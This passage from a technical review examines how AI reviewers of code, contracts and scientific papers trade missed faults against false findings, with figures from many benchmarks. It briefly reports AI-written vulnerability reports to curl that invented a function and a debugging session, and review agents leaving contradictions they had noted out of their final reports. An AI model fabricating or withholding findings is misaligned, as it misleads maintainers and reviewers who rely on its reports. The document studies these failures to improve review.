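| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6 | 74% | 47–55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.2 | 59% | 41–48% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 1.7 | 56% | 44–46% |
| GPT-6 luna | 1.6 | 55% | 43–46% |
| MiniMax M3 | 2.2 | 32% | 20–27% |

GPT-6 sol's recall is 20 points higher than GPT-5.6 sol's. For someone who reads only the first finding, the lead is at most 13 points and may be zero. Much of the newer model's gain comes from findings further down the list.

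When a report had several findings and one was right, the right one came first 59% of the time and in the first two 83% of the time. A random order would have put it first 33% of the time. Limiting each report to its first two findings would therefore have removed fairly few of the right ones. But the judge saw the findings in the reviewer's order, which may have made it more likely to credit the first.

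Longer lists did not improve the first finding. Running Claude Opus 5.5 inside a security program from Anthropic raised its average from 2.5 findings per change to 8.4. On the 260 changes the program completed, recall rose from 74% to 82%, but the upper estimate for a correct first finding stayed at 55%. The program needed about 1,500 more findings to catch 20 more known vulnerabilities. Some of the other added findings may be real, since the benchmark lists only one vulnerability per change and doesn't measure precision.

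OpenAI's Codex Security cut GPT-5.6 sol's average from 1.7 findings per change to 1.2, mostly by reporting nothing on more of the changes, but recall fell by 8 points and the first finding was correct less often.

A limit on words has a similar effect to a limit on findings. In a benchmark from September 2026, agents investigated the logs of a wiki that other AI agents had used as a message board, and wrote up what had happened in at most 3,000 words. A grader checked how many of the findings in a human investigation each report covered. When the researchers asked for a 5,000-word version, GPT-6 Astra's coverage rose by 6 points, while no other model they tested this way gained more than 3. Astra had apparently found facts that it left out of the shorter report in favour of less important ones. The benchmark didn't count false statements, so it can't show whether the longer reports were less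 accurate.

Even when the ranking is perfect, a fixed cap of five findings allows five false ones for a document with no faults and leaves out fifteen real ones for a document with twenty. A threshold based on how likely and how serious each fault is can adjust the number of findings to the document.

### When a finding is worth reporting

OpenAI's rule for code review becomes simpler if its three costs are grouped into two. If a finding is real, which has probability $p$, the reader gains $B$, after subtracting the cost of checking it. If it is false, the reader loses $C$, the cost of finding that out. Reporting it is then worthwhile when

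$$pB - (1-p)\,C > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

The right threshold therefore depends only on the ratio of $B$ to $C$.

If a false comment on a code change takes three minutes to dismiss and a real one saves an hour, the reviewer should report any problem that has more than a $3/63$, or about 5%, chance of being real. That includes even fairly weak suspicions.

Suppose a developer needs eight hours to rule out a false report of a security hole in a large program, and fixing a minor hole early is worth 16 hours. The cut-off is then $8/24$, or 33%, and a reviewer that used the 5% cut-off would waste a great deal of the developer's time. But if the hole would be severe, and finding it is worth 400 hours, the cut-off falls to 2%.

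The same calculation can help decide how long a ranked list should be. In *FLAWS*, extending GPT 5's list from six passages to ten raised the hit rate from 30% to 39%, or about 2.3 points per extra passage. If the extra passages contained nothing else useful, checking them was worthwhile only if finding the injected fault was worth more than 42 wasted checks, which is more than ten hours at 15 minutes a check. Finding a fault that invalidates a paper's main claim could easily be worth that much time, but finding a wrong citation probably isn't.

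The formula treats each finding separately and assumes that $C$ stays the same. Neither assumption holds for someone with two hours to check forty findings, because checking one means not checking another. That reader should start with the findings that offer the most expected benefit per minute and stop when the time runs out. This in effect caps the number of findings checked, but the cap depends on the reader's time rather than being fixed in advance.

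### What checking costs the curl project

The curl project maintains a widely used program and library for transferring data. Its experience shows that $C$ can rise even as AI-written reports become more accurate.

Many of the early reports were made up. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one that blamed a function that didn't exist and included a fake debugging session. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, stopped paying rewards for reports on February 1, 2026.

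The quality then improved sharply. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), posted in October, describes AI-assisted reports as "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". Stenberg's complaint now is about volume and importance. According to his slides, AI is very good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug threatens security. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and better reports take longer. A maintainer can reject a report about a nonexistent function as soon as they look for it, but when the bug is real and correctly described, they have to work out whether an attacker could use it.

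According to *Daniel's week* for April 11, 2026, curl received seven security reports in one week in April and confirmed one. Stenberg adds that reports at that time tended to describe ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. At that rate, a report is worth sending if finding a real vulnerability does more than six times as much good as a wasted check does harm. If each of the six unconfirmed reports took half a day to check, together they took three days.

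For software on billions of devices, finding a vulnerability is probably worth far more than three days. But users get most of the benefit, while a few maintainers do the checking. The formula can therefore favour sending every report even when the maintainers can't keep up. According to *Daniel's week* for October 24, 2026, about ten new reports were arriving each day, and thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for publication.

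The project responded by letting outsiders help assess less serious vulnerabilities. Since October 26, it has asked people to file those of low or medium severity as public issues, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Only high and critical ones stay private. Over the last few years, the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions were below high severity.

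Ignoring AI-written reports would have meant missing real vulnerabilities, including some that two strong AI reviewers had not found. In August, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had nothing more to report about curl. The security company AISLE then ran its own AI system and sent 29 reports, six of which became CVEs, or entries in the public register of vulnerabilities. This account comes from AISLE itself, in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026).

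On November 5, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had joined sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the service itself rated 44 of the 45 vulnerabilities as low severity and one as medium. Each came with a write-up and a way to reproduce the problem, and many had a suggested fix, which should make them quicker to check. Even at two hours each, assessing the 45 would take one person more than two working weeks.

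## Repeated passes and several agents on one document

A team that worries about missed faults can review a document several times, or give it to several agents. Suppose each pass flags 60% of the faulty clauses and 10% of the correct ones, and three passes make their mistakes independently. If the team keeps every finding, it misses a fault only when all three passes miss it, so detection rises to $1-0.4^3$, or 94%. But it also keeps a false alarm if any pass raises one, so the false-alarm rate rises to $1-0.9^3$, or 27%.

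If the team keeps only what at least two passes report, the rates are

$$3(0.6)^2(0.4)+0.6^3 \approx 65\%, \qquad 3(0.1)^2(0.9)+0.1^3 \approx 3\%$$

In a contract with 10 faulty clauses and 190 correct ones, this works out as follows. In the last two rows, the second and third passes simply repeat the first pass's verdict on half of the clauses:

| Passes and rule | Faulty clauses flagged | Correct clauses flagged | Expected false findings | Precision |
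|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 60% | 10% | 19 | 24% |
| Three independent, keep everything | 94% | 27% | 51 | 15% |
| Three independent, keep the majority | 65% | 3% | 5 | 55% |
| Three independent, keep only unanimous findings | 22% | 0.1% | 0.2 | 92% |
| Three half-repeated, keep everything | 77% | 19% | 35 | 18% |
| Three half-repeated, keep the majority | 62% | 6% | 12 | 34% |

The majority rule raises detection only because each pass finds more than half of the faults. If each pass found 30%, the majority would find 22%. Many of the reviewers described so far find less than half of the known faults, and for them a vote removes real findings along with false ones.

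### Passes that share their mistakes

Three passes by one model are seldom independent. A model that misreads a clause may misread it again, and if the evidence that clears a passage is in another document, every pass lacks it. In the half-repeated rows, keeping every finding brings detection to 77%, compared with 94% for independent passes. Sensitivity ($d'$) rises only from 1.5 for one pass to 1.6, so pooling the findings does little more than lower the reporting threshold.

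A formula from survey statistics expresses this loss as a number of independent votes. For $n$ reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The half-repeated passes have a correlation of 0.5, so the three of them are worth 1.5 independent ones.

Using models from different companies may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% expected from independent judges.

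Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below that of the three-company panel.

Agreement among agents is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because several agents can make the same mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent judges. On the 319 items where all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9%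 of the time. The answer key came from the majority of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

### Pooling whole reviews

The panels in both studies chose between fixed answers. Reviewers that write their own lists of findings can differ in more ways, and pooling those lists does find more faults. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, injected errors into scientific papers and ran one reviewing program with six different models. The best model, GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors, and all six together caught 83.3%. If the six had missed errors independently, they would have caught about 99%.

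Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many false findings the pooled list contained, but their comment counts suggest its length. On a separate set of conference papers, GPT-5.5 made about 19 comments per paper and the six models together made about 77. Merging duplicates would shorten that list, though perhaps not by much, because the models often commented on different paragraphs. The reader would have to check up to four times as many comments to gain 12 points of recall. Length was already a concern with single reviews. When Nguyen and colleagues put the program online, users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked, and complained mostly about false positives and nitpicks.

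A merging step can improve the findings as well as combine them. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), an extra model call merged up to ten independent reviews of a code change into a single report. This raised F1, and recall improved more than precision.

Other attempts to pool code reviews produced no measurable gain. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) covers votes, medians and several trained ways of combining reviewers. The combination that did best on the tuning data tied with the strongest single reviewer at 73.5%. The best result from any method was 74.5%, and the difference could be chance. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a coding agent revised its program once after reading the feedback. It passed 77% of the tasks with one reviewer and 75% with the combined findings of two. That experiment measured the revised code rather than the findings, so the second reviewer may have found more faults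 that the agent failed to fix.

Voting has a similar limit when models select studies for a literature review. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) found that models agreed closely with each other but were often wrong, so voting would correct few of their errors. It also cites an experiment by Thode and colleagues, who kept every paper that at least one model selected. As expected, this raised recall and lowered precision.

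### Telling one reviewer to keep looking

The reviewer can continue from its first answer instead of starting again. Raj and colleagues tested this on failed trajectories with a method they call Continual Search. After the reviewer gives its first diagnosis, they prompt it over three more turns to challenge that diagnosis and search for evidence it hasn't examined. For comparison, they took the same first answers and only asked the reviewer to reconsider and verify them.

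The table gives scores for each model's first answer, its answer after reconsidering, and its answer after Continual Search. Each collection has its own scoring rule, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Collection | Failed runs | Median tokens | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | 50 | 286,000 | 0.36 / 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.48 / 0.61 |
| TRAIL | 148 | 100,000 | 0.43 / 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.48 / 0.49 / 0.54 |
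| TELBench | 33 | 39,000 | 0.18 / 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.09 / 0.09 / 0.15 |
| AgentRx | 29 | 7,200 | 0.31 / 0.34 / 0.24 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.38 |
| Who&When | 126 | 2,400 | 0.52 / 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.37 / 0.35 / 0.35 |

Continual Search improved on the first answer in all three collections of long logs, probably because it made the reviewer open files it had ignored. On MegaRCA-Mix, Opus had opened 70.5% of the relevant files when it gave its first answer. By the fourth turn, it had opened 98.5% with Continual Search, compared with 75.6% when it only reconsidered its answer.

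One of the logs shows how an unopened file can lead to a false finding. The agent under review had to schedule an event, email a friend about it, and respond to the friend's reply. The reviewer read the trajectory and blamed the agent for giving up after what looked like three seconds. It then opened a configuration file and a console log, found that the agent had waited for the full simulated period and that the environment had never produced a reply, and blamed the environment instead.

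On short logs, the first answer usually already draws on most of the evidence. Raj and colleagues suggest that the extra prompts then push the model to change a sound verdict. The clearest case is GPT-5.5 on Who&When, where the number of correct answers fell from about 65 to 55 out of 126. Most of the other drops are one to three runs. The gains on TELBench are just as small, at two runs per model. On TRAIL, however, the advantage over reconsidering held up in four separate runs with Opus.

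Continual Search also did better than independent passes. On TRAIL, it scored 0.54 and cost $3.43 per trajectory. A majority vote over four answers from Opus scored 0.43, below the 0.48 of a single answer, and cost $6.52. A panel of four models also scored 0.43, for $4.73. The task in TRAIL is to find every error in the log, so the majority vote may have discarded real errors that fewer than half of the passes found.

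A reviewer can search more without reporting more false findings. In one test, the reviewer had to identify failures caused by a defect in the benchmark rather than by the agent. It caught 5% of these in its first answers and 50% after one more turn, with no false reports either time. A specialised auditing tool caught 83%, but about half of its reports were false. CR-Bench's Reflexion agent did become much noisier on a second look, but it was prompted to keep doubtful issues rather than to look for evidence. None of these results covers successful runs, so it is unclear what a reviewer would do if repeatedly prompted to search a trajectory with nothing wrong in it.

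In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), a second review of short material did no better than a single one. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 short programs, tutorials and scripts, each with five injected errors. A single review in the session that had produced the text had 26.2% precision and 28.3% recall. A second review in that session, with the first still visible, had 21.0% precision and 22.7% recall. Song describes the second review as generating more noise, but the two lists were about equally long (5.6 and 5.5 findings), and the second contained fewer of the injected errors.

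The difference between the first and second reviews was not statistically significant in the run that Song tested. A review in a fresh session, with access only to the finished text, had a precision of 31.5% and a recall of 27.1%. Its F1 score was reliably higher than that of a second review in the original session, but not reliably higher than that of a single review. Song had to exclude one of the three single-review runs because its records may not have been raw model output. The results support starting a new session for a second review, but they don't show that a review in a fresh session is better than a single ordinary review.

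### Splitting a document among five agents

Several agents can also divide the document between them. This helps when a single agent would leave much of the material unread, as Paina and colleagues found with whole repositories. But if two passages contradict each other, an agent that has only one of them can't detect the contradiction.

*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) tested this with four long documents: a fund prospectus, a licence agreement and two technical specifications. Each contained four injected contradictions between distant sections. For example, one clause in the licence agreement sent all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, while another sent disputes about termination to a court in Tokyo. Ten model configurations reviewed each document in two ways. In the first, one agent received the whole text. In the second, five agents each received some of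 the sections, and the system combined their reviews into one report. Fukui also ran the five-agent version on copies without the injected contradictions.

Some loss is unavoidable when agents divide a document. In Fukui's example, five agents divide eight sections, with three agents getting two sections each and two getting one. Only three of the 28 possible pairs of sections go to a single agent. If contradictions were equally likely between any two sections, one agent would have both of the conflicting sections only 11% of the time.

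The measured loss was about that large. Nine of the ten configurations missed between 21% and 38% of the contradictions when one agent had the whole document, and between 74% and 100% when five agents shared it. The tenth, Llama 3.3 70B, missed nearly all of them in both setups.

In these runs, the instructions assigning sections to agents mistakenly used labels from a generic technical specification, left over from an earlier project, that didn't match the four documents. Fukui discovered this before submitting the paper and ran a confirmatory test with correct labels. The test was meant to assign the two sections involved in each contradiction to different agents. Detection fell from 87.5% with one agent (70 of 80) to 15.0% with five (12 of 80), so the wrong labels were not the main cause of the drop. But this test used only one model, Claude Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning, and two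 of the four documents.

Dividing the text may not explain the whole drop either. Fukui writes that no agent knew about the others, yet in the transcripts the agents discuss a missing colleague called Emma and the politics of their group. In one run, an agent compared clauses from five sections of the agreement in its private notes and concluded that they all favoured the same party. The final report mentioned none of the four contradictions. That agent evidently knew about several parts of the document, so at least some of the loss came from what the agents left out of their reports. The scoring model was also given only the first 8,000 characters of each report, so it would have counted a contradiction mentioned later as a miss.

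### Fewer misses and more false alarms

Fukui's second result concerns the reporting threshold. The table shows how the configurations behaved with five agents. The false-alarm rate is per contradiction checked, with four checks on each of 24 reviews of clean copies. The threshold $c$ (higher means more reluctant) has no useful meaning where $d'$ is below zero:

| Configuration | Contradictions missed | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
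|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.4% | 1.0% | 0.59 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 1.0% | 0.25 | 2.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.4% | 4.2% | 0.12 | 1.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.2% | 6.2% | 0.42 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning | 73.8% | 9.4% | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.1% | 0% | 0.55 | 2.29 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 3.1% | below 0 | – |
| Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0% | below 0 | – |

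Anthropic's newer models missed fewer contradictions but raised more false alarms. Fukui interprets both changes as the result of one shift, in which the newer models needed less evidence before they reported a fault. The other developers' models rarely reported faults. They raised 3 false alarms in 480 checks, compared with 21 in 480 for the Anthropic models. They also found almost none of the contradictions, so having fewer false alarms doesn't make them more accurate reviewers.

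The evidence for a lower threshold is suggestive but limited. Fukui, the paper's only author, chose the signal-detection analysis after seeing the data. False alarms rose from 1 in 96 checks to 9 in 96. Sensitivity, which Fukui describes as roughly flat, rose from 0.12 to 0.66 over the last three Anthropic configurations, so those models may also have become better at telling contradictory documents from clean ones. The last two of these configurations are the same model with extended reasoning off and on, so comparing them doesn't show a change between generations.

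Fukui attributes the shift to Anthropic's alignment training, but the study compared finished models and didn't vary their training. Its main results also include false-alarm figures only for the five-agent reviews, so we can't tell whether splitting the document made false alarms more or less common than with one agent.

### Four specialists checking the same code

Several agents can also check the same text for different kinds of fault. This should make their errors less alike, which pooling requires. Rajan (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, built a checker on this idea with four agents, one each for correctness, security, performance and style. The agents were fixed-rule programs rather than language models. The security agent, for example, searched for dangerous function calls and for passwords written into the code.

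Rajan tested the checker on 99 code samples, 71 of them buggy. It flagged 76.1% of the buggy samples and 50% of the bug-free ones. That means it classified 68.7% of the samples correctly, while a checker that flagged every sample would have classified 71.7% correctly.

The case for using four agents was also weaker than Rajan's reported improvement of about 40 points suggests. That figure compares the four together, which were 72.4% accurate on a subset of 29 samples, with an average of 32.8% for single agents. The correctness agent alone was 75.9% accurate, so adding the other three made accuracy slightly worse. Rajan also took the low correlations between the agents' scores (0.05 to 0.25) as confirmation that they detected different bugs. But agents that flagged code at random would have uncorrelated scores too, so low correlations support this claim only if each agent can tell buggy code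 from correct code.

With its original settings, the checker flagged 75% of buggy samples and 80% of correct ones, which is no better than chance. Rajan lowered the false-alarm rate to 50% by adjusting the severity rules and the weight of each agent. If Rajan used the same 99 samples to make those adjustments, the improvement may not carry over to other code.

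## Checking each finding before it is reported

Rajan's agents raised many false alarms, and they never ran the code they judged. A system can often do better by testing each suspicion before reporting it. Many systems do this in two stages, where the first proposes findings and the second tries to refute them. The first stage can then include weak suspicions, because they don't go straight to the reader.

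*Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to find memory errors in compiled programs without access to the source code. A conventional analysis tool first traces the routes by which outside input can reach an operation that reads or writes memory. A language model then follows each route and proposes a vulnerability wherever one looks plausible. Finally, three agents test each proposal. One plans the test, another runs the program on a crafted input under a debugger, and the third gathers more evidence if the result is unclear. A crash confirms a finding only if it matches the reported location and cause.

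The proposing stage produced an average of 188 candidates per program version. The researchers tested all 623 candidates from seven of these versions, and no false finding passed the check. On the same seven versions, Claude Code reported 186 findings that matched no known vulnerability and Codex reported 24, although both could read the source code. Veritas also found 18 of the 20 known vulnerabilities in the full benchmark, compared with 7 for Claude Code and 5 for Codex. But Veritas's developers built the benchmark, and it covers only out-of-bounds memory access.

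*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to large collections of trajectories. "Scouts" read a sample and propose patterns, "investigators" test each pattern against every trajectory, and only confirmed patterns enter the report. In one confirmed pattern, 94 of 112 failed runs that used Python had code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. Twelve experts rated the system's findings slightly lower for correctness than a rival system's, though the difference could be due to chance. The rival also separated proposing from checking, so the ratings don't show what checking contributed.

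The effect of any check depends on two numbers: the share of true findings it keeps, $k_T$, and the share of false findings it keeps, $k_F$. The check multiplies recall by $k_T$, and it changes precision from $P$ to $P'$ as follows:

$$\frac{P'}{1-P'} = \frac{P}{1-P} \times \frac{k_T}{k_F}$$

If the two shares are equal, the check shortens the list without making it any more reliable.

### Findings the checker can't decide

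Suppose a reviewer proposes 100 findings, 30 of them real, and the checker sorts them like this:

| | Confirmed | Undecided | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real findings | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| False findings | 1 | 34 | 35 |

If the system reports only confirmed findings, the reader gets 16, of which 94% are real, but half of the real findings are missing. If it also reports undecided findings, the reader gets 63, of which 44% are real, and only two real findings are missing. The rule for undecided findings therefore acts as another reporting threshold.

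Veritas and Insights Generator report a finding only if they confirm it. The code reviewer OpenCodeReview also reports findings it can neither confirm nor refute. This difference can affect a large part of the list, since many findings in *PROBE* were undecided.

### From quotations to running code

Some checks can rule out more kinds of mistake than others. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) built and tested Skepthical, an AI reviewer of scientific papers. It uses several kinds of check and has separate modules for numbers, citations, mathematics and general issues.

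The weakest check is to require a quotation. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the document, which rules out findings about passages that don't exist. In Skepthical's numerics module, two models from different companies list the paper's numerical statements, quoting at least eight consecutive words around each number. A program keeps the statements for which the two models' outputs match. Another model then reads the number back from the quotation without access to those outputs. This guards against misread numbers, but a correctly quoted passage may contain no error. So the module also runs fixed calculations, such as adding up a table column and comparing the result with the printed total.

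A second model can judge whether a finding makes sense. *HalluJudge* (2026) tests how well this detects code-review comments that the code doesn't support, using comments from the software company Atlassian. The check had an F1 of 0.85 and cost less than one cent on average. About 67% of its assessments agreed with developers' preferences.

However, a second model has its own reporting threshold. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), models checked the reasoning behind vulnerability reports, and the more aggressive judges caught more injected errors but also raised more false alarms. Skepthical's general-issues module also relies on models. Two review the whole paper with a checklist, a third merges their reports, and a fourth reads the paper without a checklist.

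The checker can verify a claim about another work by fetching that work. Skepthical's citations module selects up to ten important statements from the paper, downloads the papers they cite, and asks a model whether each cited paper supports the statement. It then picks up to three more statements that look suspicious. The model may use only the attached paper, which limits the influence of what it learned about the work in training.

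Computer algebra can test an equation without relying on a model's calculation. Skepthical's mathematics module uses it to compare the two sides of an equation, including at ten random values of the variables, and another program checks the units. A model first has to translate the equation into code, so a model from a different company checks the translation. A derivation can still start from a wrong formula even if every step is valid. To check formulas that the paper under review states without deriving, the module again depends on a model's recall of the subject.

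Reproducing the fault is the strongest check, but it works best when there is a specific suspicion to test. Zheng and colleagues also tried AFL++, which runs a program on many altered inputs to make it crash. It raised no false alarms but found only 2 of the 20 vulnerabilities in eight hours per program. Veritas's targeted tests found far more. Testing each candidate cost $1.79 and took four and a half minutes, compared with $0.30 and half a minute to propose one. Testing 188 candidates one after another would cost about $340 and take 14 hours.

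### OpenCodeReview's filter

*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a code reviewer with a much more cautious check. An agent reviews each changed file and can look up other code in the repository. The same model then receives only the file's changes and the agent's comments, and deletes a comment only if the changes contradict it. It keeps any comment that depends on code elsewhere, because the agent may have found evidence there that isn't included in the check.

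The filter is meant to preserve recall, but it can't remove a false finding when the evidence against it is outside the change. For instance, it would have kept CodeRabbit's warning about an endless loop, because the server behaviour that disproved it wasn't in the code under review. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) traces 861 of 5,896 false positives to missing context from other functions, and a filter given only the change would probably keep many of those too.

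Li and colleagues tested the system on 200 code changes with 1,505 expert-verified comments. Precision is the share of generated comments that matched one of these. The rival was Codex for GPT-5.5 and Claude Code for the other models:

| Model | OpenCodeReview: precision / recall | Comments | Rival: precision / recall | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.9% / 20.0% | 889 | 7.2% / 28.9% | 5,980 |
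| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.8% / 11.7% | 465 | 15.9% / 12.7% | 1,200 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25.2% / 18.3% | 1,096 | 8.2% / 23.4% | 4,260 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.6% / 12.7% | 624 | 8.3% / 16.1% | 2,945 |
| GLM-5.1 | 28.9% / 15.7% | 820 | 8.4% / 20.8% | 3,742 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.1% / 15.5% | 728 | 27.8% / 4.9% | 266 |

With every model, OpenCodeReview had higher precision and Claude Code had higher recall. With Opus 4.6, Claude Code matched 134 more of the expert comments than OpenCodeReview did, but it wrote about 5,100 more comments, or about 38 for each extra match.

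Li and colleagues attribute OpenCodeReview's higher precision to its filter, but they didn't run the system without it. OpenCodeReview also differs from its rivals in how it selects files, which tools its agent has, and how it divides the work. With GPT-5.5, it matched 234 expert comments, while Codex matched 74. A filter that can only delete comments can't have produced that lead. The filter's own effect on precision is therefore unknown, as is the number of real findings it removes.

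### Twelve reviewers on thirty papers

Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark, from November 2026, measures both detection and false findings. They took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, none longer than 20 pages. They made three faulty copies of each paper and kept a clean copy for counting false findings. Each faulty copy had one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one general error, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the body.

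The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. In one abstract, "14 dwarf spheroidal galaxies" became 140. In another paper, an upper bound from the cited work became a lower bound. One paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so the total was 357 errors.

Twelve systems reviewed the papers. Three models each worked with two prompts: a single sentence asking for a referee report, and a structured prompt of almost 6,000 words based on Skepthical's instructions. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, used the same two prompts. The other four systems were Skepthical, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, and two small open-weight reviewers. The table leaves out the last three:

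| Reviewer | Errors found: astrophysics | Errors found: machine learning | Clean-copy flags judged false: astrophysics | Clean-copy flags judged false: machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, structured | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
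| Claude Opus 4.7, structured | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, structured | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Code, structured | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |

The Stanford reviewer, which the researchers ran only on astrophysics, found 40.7% of the errors. The two open-weight reviewers found less than 3% in either field and had the highest shares of false flags.

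The last two columns give the share of a reviewer's flags on clean copies that the graders judged clearly false, not the false-alarm rate per passage or per paper. Flags on a clean copy can be correct, because real papers contain errors of their own, and ambiguous flags don't count as false.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of flags were judged false, but the rate varied with the subject of the flag. Across systems built on frontier models, mathematics flags were false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general issues. Mathematics flags made up half of all false findings in both fields.

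These rates are less certain than the detection rates. Skepthical's own mathematics module graded every system's mathematics flags, so if the module made the same mistake twice, it would probably have passed a false flag from Skepthical. The models that graded general issues agreed only weakly with one another, and no human checked their grades. For detection, one of the researchers did check the grading, on a single paper, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions.

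The specialist modules helped unevenly. In astrophysics, the numerics module's report identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that Skepthical found, and the citations module identified 11 of 21. The mathematics module identified only 7 of 31, so most of those detections came from models reading the whole paper. When the numerics and citations modules missed an error, it was usually because they had never selected the statement for checking.

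Fetching the cited papers made the clearest difference. Skepthical, which does this, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could also have downloaded the papers but never did. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, probably because the models had already been trained on more of that literature.

### When a smaller number of false findings is a larger percentage

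With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags on clean copies of the machine-learning papers, and 12 of them were false. With the structured prompt, it raised 69 flags, and 9 were false. The number of false flags fell by a quarter, but their share of all flags rose from 9.2% to 13.0%.

This happened because the structured prompt made the reviewer more selective about general issues, where its flags were rarely wrong. The number of flags that weren't false fell from 119 to 60, a much larger drop than in the false ones. But GPT-5.5 found 81.1% of the injected errors with this prompt, up from 63.9%. Someone comparing only the percentages of false flags would have chosen the other prompt, which missed more errors and produced more false flags.

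Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that named the four kinds of error but gave little guidance on how to check for them. In astrophysics, it produced most of the structured prompt's gain in detection, but 17% to 27% of the single models' flags were false, compared with 3% to 6% with the structured prompt. Most of the extra false flags concerned mathematics. In machine learning, the single models had similar shares of false flags with both prompts.

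With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 found about as many errors as Skepthical in both fields, but 17.1% of its flags in astrophysics and 21.4% in machine learning were false, compared with 2.8% and 4.0% for Skepthical. Skepthical's checks may therefore mainly reduce false findings rather than improve detection, though the grading of mathematics flags could exaggerate this advantage. Skepthical also cost $2.41 and took 24 minutes per paper, compared with an average of $0.55 and about two minutes for a single model with the structured prompt.

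### The price in missed faults

Checks also remove real findings. Nethermind sells an AI auditor for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), and its *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) reports that validation cut the auditor's recall from 74% to 67%. The benchmark consists of 120 selected vulnerabilities from 40 code repositories (*Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, 2026), so validation removed about eight real findings, or roughly one in ten of those the auditor had made.

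Whether validation was worthwhile depends on how many false findings it removed, which Nethermind doesn't report. If it removed one in ten false findings, the same share as real ones, precision didn't change. If it removed nine in ten, the odds that a remaining finding was real rose ninefold. EVMBench can't show how many of the removed findings were false, because it lists only some of the real vulnerabilities in each repository.

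*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* provides independent figures for a check that runs code. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs both versions. (Farrag's agent usually ran only its own corrected version.) There are four main outcomes:

- Both versions pass the tests and give the same outputs. The fix was unnecessary, so the filter accepts the program.
- The original passes and the fix fails. The filter accepts the program.
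- The original fails and the fix passes. The rejection stands.
- Both fail. The filter falls back on the benchmark's own tests and asks the model to judge again, up to twice. If that doesn't settle the matter, the rejection stands.

These are the averages for five models before and after filtering:

| Benchmark | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
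| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
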